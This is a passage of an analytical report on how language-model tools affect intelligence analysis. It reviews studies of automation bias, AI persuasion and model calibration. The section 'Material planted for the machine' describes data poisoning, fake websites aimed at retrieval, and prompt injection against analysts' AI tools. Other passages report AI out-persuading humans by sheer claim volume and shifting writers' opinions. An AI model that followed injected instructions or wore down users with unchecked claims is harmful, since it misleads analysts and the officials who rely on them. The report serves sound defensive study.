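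Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied three things about the advice: whether it was attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser was described as having undergone "extensive testing and training" on such aircraft or as still being tested and trained, and whether the advice was right or wrong. This produced eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and had no chance to change their answer. The wording was otherwise the same, so a gap between the AI and human conditions reflects the label on the advice.

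Participants changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. They followed a well-tested human adviser most often, but when advisers were still being tested, they preferred the AI. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may see even an unfinished algorithm as less prone to mistakes than an untrained person.

Their main interest was in how reliance changes with knowledge of AI. They gave each participant a score based on a short quiz, on how much the person had heard or read about AI, and on experience with programming and AI products. They expected a curve. People who know nothing about AI would be wary of it, people who know a little would trust it too much, and people who know a lot would fall somewhere in between. The estimated chance that a participant changed an answer after AI advice did rise and fall as they expected:

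| Measure of AI background | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The experiment compared different people at one moment, so it does not show that a person moves along the curve as she learns. If she does, a one-hour introduction to chatbots could take an analyst from the wary end to the trusting middle, which is not what her agency wants from training. There is also little data for the right-hand end of the curve, since only 25 of roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

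A bigger problem with reading the curve as a measure of automation bias is that it shows how readily people changed their answers to follow the AI, including when the AI was right. Horowitz and Kahn also report a measure closer to good judgment, the share of sound decisions about whether to follow the algorithm. Among people who had done badly in practice, that share rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This is better evidence for the value of knowing about AI than the curve is.

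People deferred to the AI less when they were confident in their own ability. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answer more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. Participants also changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds than in the easier ones. The description of the AI's testing made a substantial difference to people with above-average trust in AI, but little difference to people who generally distrusted it. So an agency that shares its test results with its analysts may improve the judgment of those inclined to use the tool but have little effect on sceptics.

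### Future officers do better, up to a point

Horowitz and Kahn justified testing the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and would have no reason to do it differently from the public. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, who were headed for military careers. The course director invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed the test. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the original public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

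The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to find the answer themselves, Kahn and colleagues counted such errors in 3.9% of the cadets' trials and 9.0% of the public's. These shares include trials in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and knowledge of AI, they estimate that when the advice was wrong, a cadet had an 8.3% chance of following it and a member of the public had an 18.2% chance. The cadets also sensibly gave more weight to well-tested advisers, changing their answers almost twice as often for them as for advisers still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference to the cadets.

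Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching on AI and decision-making may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. Other explanations are possible. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had come out. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct during practice, compared with 52% for the public. The statistical model adjusts for that gap in skill, but it cannot adjust for other differences between the public and people who apply to West Point and get in. In the same model, knowledge of AI did not significantly predict who would follow bad advice, which fits poorly with the theory that AI education made the difference.

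The cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues counted good advice as rejected in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's, and concluded that people were far more likely to dismiss good advice than to accept bad advice. That conclusion needs some care, because the trials counted seem to include rounds in which the cadet had already given the answer that the AI recommended. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, four-ninths of them with AI advice, which comes to about 524 trials, close to the 516 reported in the paper. A cadet who keeps a correct answer after the AI agrees with it has not rejected anything. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment is decent evidence that the cadets resisted bad advice better, but weak evidence about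 how often people wrongly distrust AI.

The study also could not measure omissions, because every participant looked at every aircraft. An analyst who relies on software to pick thirty items out of several thousand may never see the rest.

### Consultants and doctors with language models

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, tested work closer to an office job than identifying an aircraft, which takes ten seconds and has one clear answer. The researchers gave 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group realistic assignments, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. On one set of tasks that suited the model, inventing and marketing a new product, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better.

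The researchers chose another task to be just beyond the model's abilities. Consultants had to advise a company on its brands using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet alone pointed to a wrong answer, but the notes contained the details needed to correct it. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with 60% to 70% of those with AI. This result is worrying for intelligence analysts, who also have to compare numbers with reports from human sources.

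GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models might well solve that problem. But users still cannot easily tell from the look of a task whether a model can do it, which is the difficulty Dell'Acqua and colleagues identified. Better models can do more tasks, but their remaining failures may be more surprising because they occur on harder questions that users are less able to judge.

*AI Consilium* (2026) reviews more recent evidence from medicine. In an early trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 did not reason about diagnoses significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a later trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about treating patients but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI help improved diagnosis, but doctors working with the AI did not reliably beat the AI alone.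 This may be partly because doctors relied on the AI too little. But when Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations, the clinicians' accuracy fell, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not eliminate the effect.

The closest match to an agency chatbot is a system that searches a document collection and cites what it finds. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested such a system with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing the system's answer and its sources. They also judged whether each source supported the answer, and were told to ignore whether they thought the answer was correct.

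The system raised physicians' average accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. Physicians replaced a wrong answer with a right one in 110 cases and did the reverse in 23. When they started out right and the system was wrong, they kept their own answer about 65% of the time.

That average combines two very different results. When the physicians saw no support in the citations for a wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one citation seemed to support the system's wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the physicians may also have felt least sure about the questions with persuasive sources. Still, checking the sources, as guides to chatbots recommend, did not reliably stop the physicians from giving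 up a correct answer.

The same thing could happen to our analyst. The chatbot tells her that A is about to test a missile and cites three reports. She opens them and finds fuel trucks in one, cancelled leave in another and the ministry official in the third. Each partly supports the answer. She might not notice that all three would also be consistent with a rehearsal, or that the chatbot did not cite the report in which the fuel trucks drove home.

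Doctors can trust the same AI tool too much in some cases and too little in others. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians reviewing a reasoning model's work had an over-reliance rate of 27.4% (trusting wrong outputs) and an aversion rate of 52.9% (distrusting right ones). Both rates were lower with a system that could use tools and show what it had done. An average acceptance rate can therefore mislead an agency that wants to know whether its staff trust AI too much. Analysts may accept a tool's output about as often as it is right, but still accept wrong outputs and reject right ones.

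### Can a chatbot talk an analyst round?

A chatbot can also argue with its user. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares leading models with skilled human persuaders. Oxford University, the UK AI Security Institute and partner institutions released the preprint in June 2026, and the revised version includes a follow-up done in September. It covers four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

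In the basic design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Competitive debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of major international tournaments, moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give part of a £1 payment to charity.

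The AI seems to have been more persuasive mainly because it said more. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters they had coached. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods, as whether they felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate.

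None of these people was an intelligence analyst, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade. A tool for summarising reports has no such instruction, and its user knows that she must defend what she writes. The AI's lead over human persuaders was only modestly smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). But even the more knowledgeable participants were members of the public, with far less expertise than an analyst who specialises in a foreign missile force.

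The finding about volume is more likely to apply. Nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes. A chatbot that answers each of the analyst's doubts with another page of supporting detail could wear down her scepticism even if nobody had instructed it to, particularly late in the afternoon. The effects in the experiments faded from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. That fading matters for elections, but it would come too late to help an official who read the assessment the next morning.

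An AI tool that helps with drafting may influence an analyst's views even if it doesn't argue for anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which people wrote with a chatbot's help. Both the opinions in their text and their own opinions shifted towards those the model suggested. If the CIA's planned AI co-workers help draft key judgments, an analyst who edits a draft may come to believe it and sincerely defend it to her supervisor.

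### Experts who ignore good advice

The best evidence against a simple story of over-trust comes from research on forecasting. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people the same advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a person. One question asked for the probability that a cyber attack would lead to sanctions, according to Boston University's summary of the research, also titled *Algorithm Appreciation*. An intelligence analyst could easily face the same question. Ordinary participants gave the advice more weight when they were told it came from an algorithm.

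In one experiment, experienced forecasters who worked in national security for the US government relied on an algorithm's advice less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Their work makes them more like intelligence analysts than cadets, consultants or doctors are. The usual warnings about AI would encourage their mistake of relying on the algorithm too little.

The experiment is old by this field's standards. The advice was a number with no explanation or citations, and the experts were not yet used to working with chatbots. People who disregard a number may find a well-argued page harder to dismiss. Still, the result undercuts the assumption that specialists need protection only from trusting advice too much.

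Trusting a machine too little can be as deadly as trusting it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

### Does tradecraft protect analysts?

There are good reasons to hope that training keeps analysts from trusting AI advice too much. Analysts learn to ask how a source could know something, to separate reports from inferences and to consider other explanations. If they treat a chatbot's answer like a tip from an unproven source, they will catch much of what the consultants and doctors missed. The cadets' results suggest that some combination of selection, skill and training can reduce errors of commission.

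Parasuraman and Manzey, however, concluded that both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not cure complacency, and that training and instructions do not reliably prevent automation bias. This makes sense if limited attention causes the problem, because analysts who learn better questions to ask in a course on source evaluation still have no extra time to ask them.

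Tradecraft methods have also had disappointing results in tests without AI. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared British analysts newly trained in the analysis of competing hypotheses, which uses a grid of hypotheses and evidence, with untrained colleagues from the same intake. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group's final probabilities were slightly more accurate. The study tested only one technique on one artificial problem, so it cannot settle the value of tradecraft as a whole. Even so, it means an agency should test whether its training protects analysts from a persuasive chatbot before relying on it.

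The other groups resemble analysts in different ways. The cadets share a national-security career, but their task was quick and visual and had a definite answer. The consultants' brand problem is much closer to analytic work because they had to reconcile conflicting documents. However, they did not have to ask whether anyone had planted false evidence, and no chain of reviewers checked their work. Doctors have comparable expertise and make serious decisions on incomplete evidence. But they can check their judgments against an established body of medical knowledge, and they often find out whether a diagnosis was right, whereas our analyst may never learn why A did not launch.

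Laboratory experiments could overstate or understate over-reliance in an agency. Participants with ten seconds to answer have more reason to defer than an analyst with a day. But Horowitz and Kahn's advisers were wrong far more often than any tool an agency would keep, and Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people become less careful with a more reliable aid. Most experiments also last under an hour, which is too short for people to form a habit of not checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that long-term research on how people use chatbots is still scarce.

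Some trained analysts will therefore probably accept wrong outputs, more often when they are busy and when the citations look sound, and some of their colleagues will probably ignore outputs that are right. Neither the 9% from the aircraft test nor the 15 of 23 cases in which a physician gave up a correct answer is a reasonable estimate for the CIA. No public experiment seems to have given serving analysts language model output with planted errors, under a normal deadline, and counted how many of the errors reached the final draft. An agency could run such an experiment with forty old reports, adding a false sentence or two to the summary of each.

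## What happens to sourcing, alternatives and stated confidence?

An assessment can mislead the White House even if every sentence in it is true. It may count one source twice, or leave out the explanation that later turns out to be right. ODNI wrote its tradecraft standards on sourcing, alternatives and uncertainty to prevent such faults, but it wrote them for people who did their own reading. A language model can undermine each standard, often without stating anything false.

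### From red lights to "evasive" driving

To work out what an AI tool must do to keep information apart from judgment, McMahon uses his invented surveillance team, whose suspect ran stop lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street. He sets three requirements for the way a tool reports facts:

- The analyst must be able to replicate the finding. The tool therefore cites the documents it used, and she can open them and match them to its answer.
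- The tool must be faithful to the source. It shows which words come directly from the record, for instance by putting them in quotation marks.
- The tool must not characterise the facts unless she asks it to. It adds no label or qualifier that gives them a meaning the record lacked.

A summary that the man "drove evasively" could meet the first requirement, since it might cite the right report. It fails the other two, because the team never used the word and nobody asked for an interpretation. The error grows when other tools and people build on the summary. A second program condenses the case file for a supervisor and writes that the subject "used counter-surveillance measures". A briefing then describes him as trained in counter-surveillance, though he may have been lost, drunk or late for a train.

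McMahon would allow the tool to interpret facts. It may suggest that the driving points to counter-surveillance if it also gives the facts and cites a source that describes what counter-surveillance looks like, so that the analyst can judge whether the description fits. He also wants the tool to revise its inferences when the facts change. If a later report shows that somebody else was driving the car, the analyst can quickly withdraw the inference as long as the file still contains the team's observations and their source, but if all that remains is the word "evasively" in four documents, somebody has to find each of them.

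These tests are sensible, but they catch what a tool adds better than what it leaves out. Suppose the team had also noted an ambulance with its siren on behind the car. A summary could quote the stop lights and the one-way street word for word, omit the ambulance, and still pass all three tests. Replication can also be difficult because a language model may summarize the same material differently from one day to the next. The analyst can check the citations again, but she may not be able to reproduce the wording or the choice of facts.

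McMahon thinks AI tools may well be able to meet the standards, but his paper proposes the tests without running them. Other researchers have measured little. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies. More than 20 named hallucination as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system hallucinated. It reported a rate of 4%, under favourable conditions that other researchers cannot reproduce. The studies covered collection and analysis well but paid much less attention to verification and reporting, the stages where someone would have to catch errors.

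The standards also require analysts to state the assumptions behind a judgment. A model can supply a paragraph of assumptions, but *After the Intelligence Cycle*, a Cipher Brief article by practitioners building an AI-based intelligence team, points out that a model's account of its own reasoning is not a reliable record of why it reached a conclusion. If our missile analyst writes that she assumes the ministry official has no motive to lie, her supervisor can ask her why, and she may change her mind. If he asks the model, he gets another plausible paragraph. The written assumptions meet the standard in form, but they may have had nothing to do with the judgment.

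### One source counted twice

Some simple arithmetic shows what circular reporting does to a judgment. The figures are illustrative.

Before any reports come in, our analyst thinks a missile test is as likely as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. She then receives a report that would be three times as likely if A were about to test as if it were not, which triples the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. A second, independent report of equal strength triples them again to 9 to 1, or 90%. If the second report is instead an AI summary of the first, it contains no new information, and the odds should stay at 3 to 1.

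| What the analyst has | Correct odds of a test | Probability | Term in ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | 1 to 1 | 50% | roughly even chance |
| One report | 3 to 1 | 75% | likely |
| Two independent reports | 9 to 1 | 90% | very likely |
| One report and an AI summary of it | 3 to 1 | 75% | likely |

An analyst who mistakes the AI summary for a second source writes "very likely" instead of "likely". The official who reads this then believes there is a one-in-ten chance that A will not launch, when the evidence supports a one-in-four chance.

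Few analysts would make this mistake with the summary and the original side by side, but it is easier to make after some time has passed. Suppose a chatbot summarises the ministry official's report, and an analyst at another agency uses the summary in his own product, which goes into a shared database. A month later, our analyst's search tool retrieves both the official's report and the other agency's product, and accurately cites them as two documents from two agencies.

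Analysts mistook reports with a shared source for independent ones long before they had AI, but language models make the mistake harder to see. People often recognise a shared source by an odd phrase or a repeated spelling mistake, and a model that rewrites the text removes such clues. McMahon adds that an analyst may not know when or how an AI tool helped to produce the findings she is building on. He thinks any declaration about AI use in searching and sorting would be uncertain at best, because programs already do so much of that work.

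The same technology could reduce the problem. In the system that The Cipher Brief's practitioners describe, every item carries a record of its source, the program action that brought it up and the decisions analysts made about it. The analyst could then trace both citations back to the ministry official in seconds, which she could never have done with paper files. The record would also protect her from the opposite mistake, treating two independent reports as one and writing "likely" when "very likely" was right. The practitioners are promoting their own product, and they concede that it doesn't yet have a long track record. The idea also works only if every agency's tools keep the record when they pass text along.

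### How the list of explanations gets shorter

The analyst began with three hypotheses: A is about to test a missile, A is rehearsing a test, or A is staging activity for satellites to see. She could instead have started by asking a chatbot, "How likely is A to test a missile before the summit?"

The analyst's question names one hypothesis, so the answer will probably focus on it and present the fuel trucks and the cancelled leave as signs of a coming test. She may still think of a rehearsal, because she has seen one before, but she might not consider that the activity is a show staged for satellites. If so, she never asks the collectors for the evidence that would reveal it. Her first exchange with the chatbot then becomes part of the input for her next question, and later for the outline and the draft. The first framing has shaped every stage of the draft her supervisor reads, and nothing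 in it shows him that a third hypothesis is missing.

Okumura's experiment gives some support to the idea that a question's wording decides whether alternatives appear. Models dropped their caution about causes when the prompt called for business advice, but the drop depended on the kind of advice. In five of the six scenarios, the user already had an action in mind and wanted help to propose, start or explain it, and only one of 200 answers gave a specific alternative explanation for the figures. In the sixth, the user asked how to judge the matter, and 34 of 40 answers gave such an explanation.

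The models could evidently produce the alternatives, because when Okumura asked them in a single follow-up sentence to reconsider the judgment from the perspective of causal relationships, between 73% and 100% of each model's answers met his standard. That is encouraging for analysts who know to ask, but the first answer looks complete, so others may not notice that anything is missing. The comparison between types of question is weak evidence, because it rests on one scenario against five and Okumura drew the distinction only after seeing the results.

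Another risk arises when many analysts use the same model. Suppose analysts at the CIA, the DIA and the NSA all put the missile question to one commercial system. The system gives each of them roughly the interpretation that is most common in its training text, perhaps that A likes to launch something before a summit. When they meet to coordinate the assessment, each takes the others' agreement as support. This is circular reporting of opinions rather than facts. Coordination is supposed to bring out dissent, but nobody has formed a dissenting view. A junior analyst who would once have argued the point with an older colleague may have already settled it privately with the chatbot.

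Most of this is an inference from how the models work, and groups of analysts have converged on wrong answers without AI, as they did over Iraq. But one finding fits the worry. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put numbers on words such as "unlikely". When the models also had to explain their answers, each model's answers tended to become more consistent, while the differences between models grew. If the same happened with larger questions, an agency with one chatbot would get uniform answers, and its disagreements with another agency might partly reflect which company supplied each agency's chatbot.

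### Can models do structured analysis?

Advocates reply that AI can lengthen the list of explanations as easily as shorten it. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity launched a research programme along these lines, called REASON, in 2023. *LLMs to Fill the Void*, a policy memo by an undergraduate named Bokhari, says that REASON directs analysts to relevant information they have not considered, including evidence against their view, compares competing explanations, and exposes gaps in the reasoning. This is a better design than a chatbot that answers first, because the analyst has to commit to a view before the machine responds. The memo describes the programme's aims but gives no results.

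*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models come up with hypotheses. The researchers built 988 cases from finished documents, such as research papers, company filings and reports on transport and chemical accidents. For each case, an AI system removed the conclusions and kept the facts. Fifteen models then had to propose explanations or predictions worth investigating.

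Each model did this in two ways. In one, it answered straight away. In the other, it could choose from 12 techniques adapted from a textbook for intelligence analysts, including the analysis of competing hypotheses, and carry its notes from one step to the next. Another model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into ratings, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses.

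The best and worst models were rated more than 360 points apart when they answered straight away. Three models rated higher than the hypotheses the researchers extracted from the original documents. In accident investigations, which have well-established procedures, only one model did.

The techniques had no consistent effect. One model gained 88 points, while one of the two strongest lost nearly 60. Weak models were about as likely to benefit as strong ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the steps sometimes shortened the list of candidate hypotheses, which the techniques are meant to expand. Similarly, training in competing hypotheses did not make the British analysts' probabilities more accurate in Mandel's experiment.

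This is good evidence that strong models can propose sensible explanations for a set of facts, but much weaker evidence that they can do an analyst's job. The judge rated whether hypotheses were well grounded, distinct and useful, but did not check which turned out to be true. Human experts ranked the models in much the same order overall, although agreement was considerably lower in biomedicine. None of the cases, which included a burst pipe at a chemical plant, came from intelligence work, where an adversary may be trying to deceive the analyst.

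Cybersecurity offers a closer comparison, because its analysts do face adversaries who hide their tracks. Results there depend heavily on the form of the test, as two evaluations contrasted by Palmieri and colleagues show. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the model GPT-4o scored 91.25%, against an average of 72.24% for 30 human experts. The other evaluation followed the steps a threat analyst actually takes, which are sorting incoming material, searching further and drafting a report. None of the models tested described complex attackers or wrote reports to a standard that analysts would accept.

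Models have been improving at this kind of work, though unevenly. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested several models on 229 questions about security incidents. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about how attackers had run their malicious code, while older models stayed below 65%. On how the attackers had first got in, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 71%, slightly below the 74% scored by its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Stronger models have come out since, so an agency should not treat these figures as the limit of what models can do.

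Even a model that did these exercises well might not improve the assessment. According to McMahon, the standard on alternatives requires each one to be plausible, to come with its assumptions, and to include an explanation of why it was less persuasive than the main judgment. A model can fill in all of that in seconds, and the analyst can paste it below a judgment she had already reached. The Cipher Brief's article on tradecraft reform warns that the standards may decay into a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". That warning was about human bureaucracy, but a model would make it much easier to meet the standards only on paper.

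### What a stated 95% measures

Chatbots will readily give a percentage if an analyst asks how likely an answer is to be right. The reliability of that percentage depends on the model's calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% turn out to be right.

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) distinguishes two senses of calibration. The usual one is whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The second is whether the model gives higher confidence to the answers it gets right than to those it gets wrong. A model that attached 79% confidence to every claim, and was right 79% of the time, would be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, but its confidence scores wouldn't help an analyst who can check only three of forty claims decide which ones to check.

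*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on six sets of questions. On average, the models reported 88% confidence in their answers and got 79% right. Like people, they were most overconfident on hard questions and were underconfident on easy ones.

To vary the difficulty precisely, the researchers gave the models a person's sex and minimum age and asked for a guess at the age at death, along with the chance that the guess would be within a certain number of years. They calculated the true chance from official life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%. Across all of these questions, stated confidence was far closer to the true chance for models that reason at length before they answer, averaging 53.5% against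 a true 54.2%. For ordinary chat models, it averaged 66.5% against a true 52.8%.

A newer test, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), used 200 private multiple-choice questions and the Brier score, which forecasters also use to grade themselves. Each answer's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that gives 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Someone who guessed among four options and stated 25% confidence every time would average 0.1875.

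The two best of the 15 models had Brier scores of 0.103, about level with the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst, at 0.367, was one of Google's more recent models, so an agency cannot assume that an upgrade will improve calibration. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested only one human volunteer, and the Brier score also rewards a model for answering more questions correctly, so 0.103 does not measure calibration alone. Still, the best models' stated confidence seems to reflect, at least partly, whether their answers are right, contrary to an old claim about language models. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more consistent with themselves, cites evidence that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training.

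Intelligence questions are probably closer to the hard end of these tests, and many never get a known answer. For those that do, such as the one about the missile test, The Cipher Brief's practitioners propose storing every judgment as the analyst made it and giving it a Brier score once the outcome is known. Agencies could do the same for a model's figures.

Even a well-calibrated model's percentage is not equivalent to an analyst's confidence level. Suppose the chatbot answers, "The order to test has gone out (95% confident)." The figure may be fair as a reading of the file, because the ministry official did report this. But his report is reliable only if he was in a position to know and told the truth. An analyst's confidence level has to account for both, and our analyst's is low because he is the only source. If she turns the chatbot's 95% into "high confidence", she tells the White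 House that the evidence is strong, when she knows only that the chatbot found the claim in the file.

Her confidence and the chatbot's figure can also change separately. When she discovers that the newspaper got its story from the same official, her confidence should drop, but the chatbot's figure may stay the same because both documents still include the claim that the order has gone out.

Petridis and colleagues had their 19 models assign numbers to 11 expressions of probability, from "impossible" to "certain", and compared the results with a benchmark that pools 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people do, but tended to give higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. On the ICD 203 scale, 37% is "unlikely" and 51% is a "roughly even chance". The scale does not include "possible",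 so when a source uses it, whoever writes the assessment has to replace it, and a model may choose a stronger term than the source intended.

An agency could reduce this problem by giving the model the official table, which Petridis and colleagues did not do. Belem and colleagues, whom they cite, found that models interpret the same expression as a higher probability when it accompanies a statement they already treat as true, and that this bias is much larger in models than in people. It may be harder to correct. If the training text is full of reports of A's past launches, the model could change the official's cautious "perhaps" to "probably" in its summary.

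Analysts are also liable to misjudge how accurate the model is. Petridis and colleagues cite research by Steyvers and colleagues in which people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers and became more confident when the explanation was longer, whether or not the answer was right. Because a model can write at length about anything, a long explanation from one isn't a sign of time spent on the problem, as it would be from a colleague.

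### Material planted for the machine

So far, the sources have been honest, or at least not written to influence the software. A foreign intelligence service that knows its opponents use language models to process information has a reason to write text that influences those models.

A hostile service could publish false stories where AI developers are likely to gather training text, and wait for the next generation of models to absorb them. Retrieval is quicker to exploit, because a false article only has to be online and match the question when an analyst asks it. The service could also hide instructions in a document, in the hope that a model will follow them instead of the user's. McMahon mentions both data poisoning and this last method, called prompt injection, among the recognised weaknesses of language models.

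In the missile case, suppose country A sets up five websites that each report, in different words, that the order to test has gone out. An analyst who opened them might notice that all five were new and named no sources. A summary could reduce them to "multiple outlets report", leaving out the details that would have made her suspicious. If she let each site triple the odds, as in the earlier example, they would rise from even to 243 to 1, or more than 99%. But the stories are not evidence of whether A will launch. If she knew that A had written them, they would support the third hypothesis, that A is putting on a show.

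Tools that read public material, such as the CIA's Osiris, are the most exposed to false information because anyone can publish it. Classified collections are harder to reach, but a double agent can still put false reports into them.

Little is known about how often such an attack would succeed. Palmieri and colleagues cite research on poisoned cyber-threat databases and on misinformation in open-source intelligence communities. But in the studies they reviewed, developers had tested their AI agents only under benign conditions. The only hallucination rate reported in those studies, 4%, therefore does not show how the same system would handle documents written to deceive it.

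## Can analysts and reviewers still catch the errors?

White House officials can rarely spot a false sentence in an intelligence report, so analysts and their reviewers have to catch it before the report gets there. They missed many errors even before AI. According to The Cipher Brief's article on tradecraft reform, Sherman Kent, Richards Heuer and the other designers of modern tradecraft assumed that analysts are as prone to cognitive bias as anyone else. AI introduces different kinds of errors, and reviewers often have less time to find them.

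### What each reviewer checks

The analyst checks the chatbot's summary against the reports, and she is the only person in the chain likely to open them. Her supervisor knows country A well but has read little of this week's reporting, so he concentrates on whether the judgment follows from the evidence and what else could explain the fuel trucks. The editors look for unclear sentences, misused probability terms, and an opening that is stronger than the rest of the page supports. Analysts at other agencies compare the draft with what they know. For example, one at the NSA may remember that the officer in the intercepted call cancels leave every spring.

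Everyone who handles a report after the analyst relies on her having read the sources she cites. This used to be a fairly safe assumption, because she could hardly have written the report without reading them. A chatbot can now produce a page with dozens of plausible citations to sources that nobody has opened. Pfaff notes in her article for the CIA that reviewers must evaluate the credibility of text partly written by a machine. Supervisors usually cannot tell from the draft which paragraphs the machine wrote.

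The supervisor would also like to know what the analyst considered and rejected. The Cipher Brief's practitioners point out that a finished document leaves out the alternative hypotheses and how the sources were weighed. In the past he could ask her, and she would remember why she had rejected a rehearsal as an explanation. If the chatbot never mentioned a rehearsal, she has no such reasoning to recall. The practitioners propose keeping a record of each step, which would help him, but a supervisor with a dozen drafts to clear is unlikely to read the record for each one.

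Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect. Suppose, for illustration, that three reviewers (a supervisor, an editor and the other agencies) each miss 80% of the false claims. If they work independently, about 51% of the false claims get past all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the editor checks less carefully because the supervisor has signed, and the other agencies do the same because the editor has finished, the share is closer to 80%.

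### Why the errors get through

An analyst who does not understand a topic often writes a muddled sentence about it or puts a hedge in an odd place, and an experienced supervisor learns to question those passages. A language model writes just as smoothly when it has no support for a claim. Good editors have always smoothed bad prose too, but they did it after the supervisor had seen the draft. Pfaff warns, without offering data, that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight and pass on an illusion of understanding to their colleagues.

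Omissions are even harder to catch. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) offers a theory of why reviewers miss them in safety engineering, where teams list the ways a machine could hurt someone. Engineers who start from an AI's list spend most of their effort checking its items, because that work has a clear end and shows progress, while searching for missing items is open-ended. If they do find a missing item, they may doubt themselves because the AI did not list it.

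Siddique gives an example with 100 hazards. An engineer working alone finds 85 of them, and the AI finds 65. With his usual ability, the engineer would find about 30 of the 35 that the AI missed, for a total of 95. But Siddique assumes that the AI's categories narrow the range of hazards the engineer can think of to 80% of normal, that he spends only 30% of his effort looking for new ones, that he keeps 70% of the findings the AI lacks, and that managers cut his time to 60% of normal. Multiplied together, these factors leave him with about a tenth of his usual ability. He finds 3 of the 35, so the total is 68, which is 17 fewer than he would have found without the AI.

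Siddique acknowledges measuring none of these values. The four effects probably also overlap, since an engineer may put little effort into new hazards because he is short of time, and multiplying them would then exaggerate the loss. For both reasons, the 68 is not a forecast for an intelligence agency. But the mechanism is plausible, and Siddique rightly notes that it is hard to detect, because two hazard tables can look identical when one team thought hard and the other lightly edited an AI's list. A supervisor who compares two pages on the missile test has the same difficulty.

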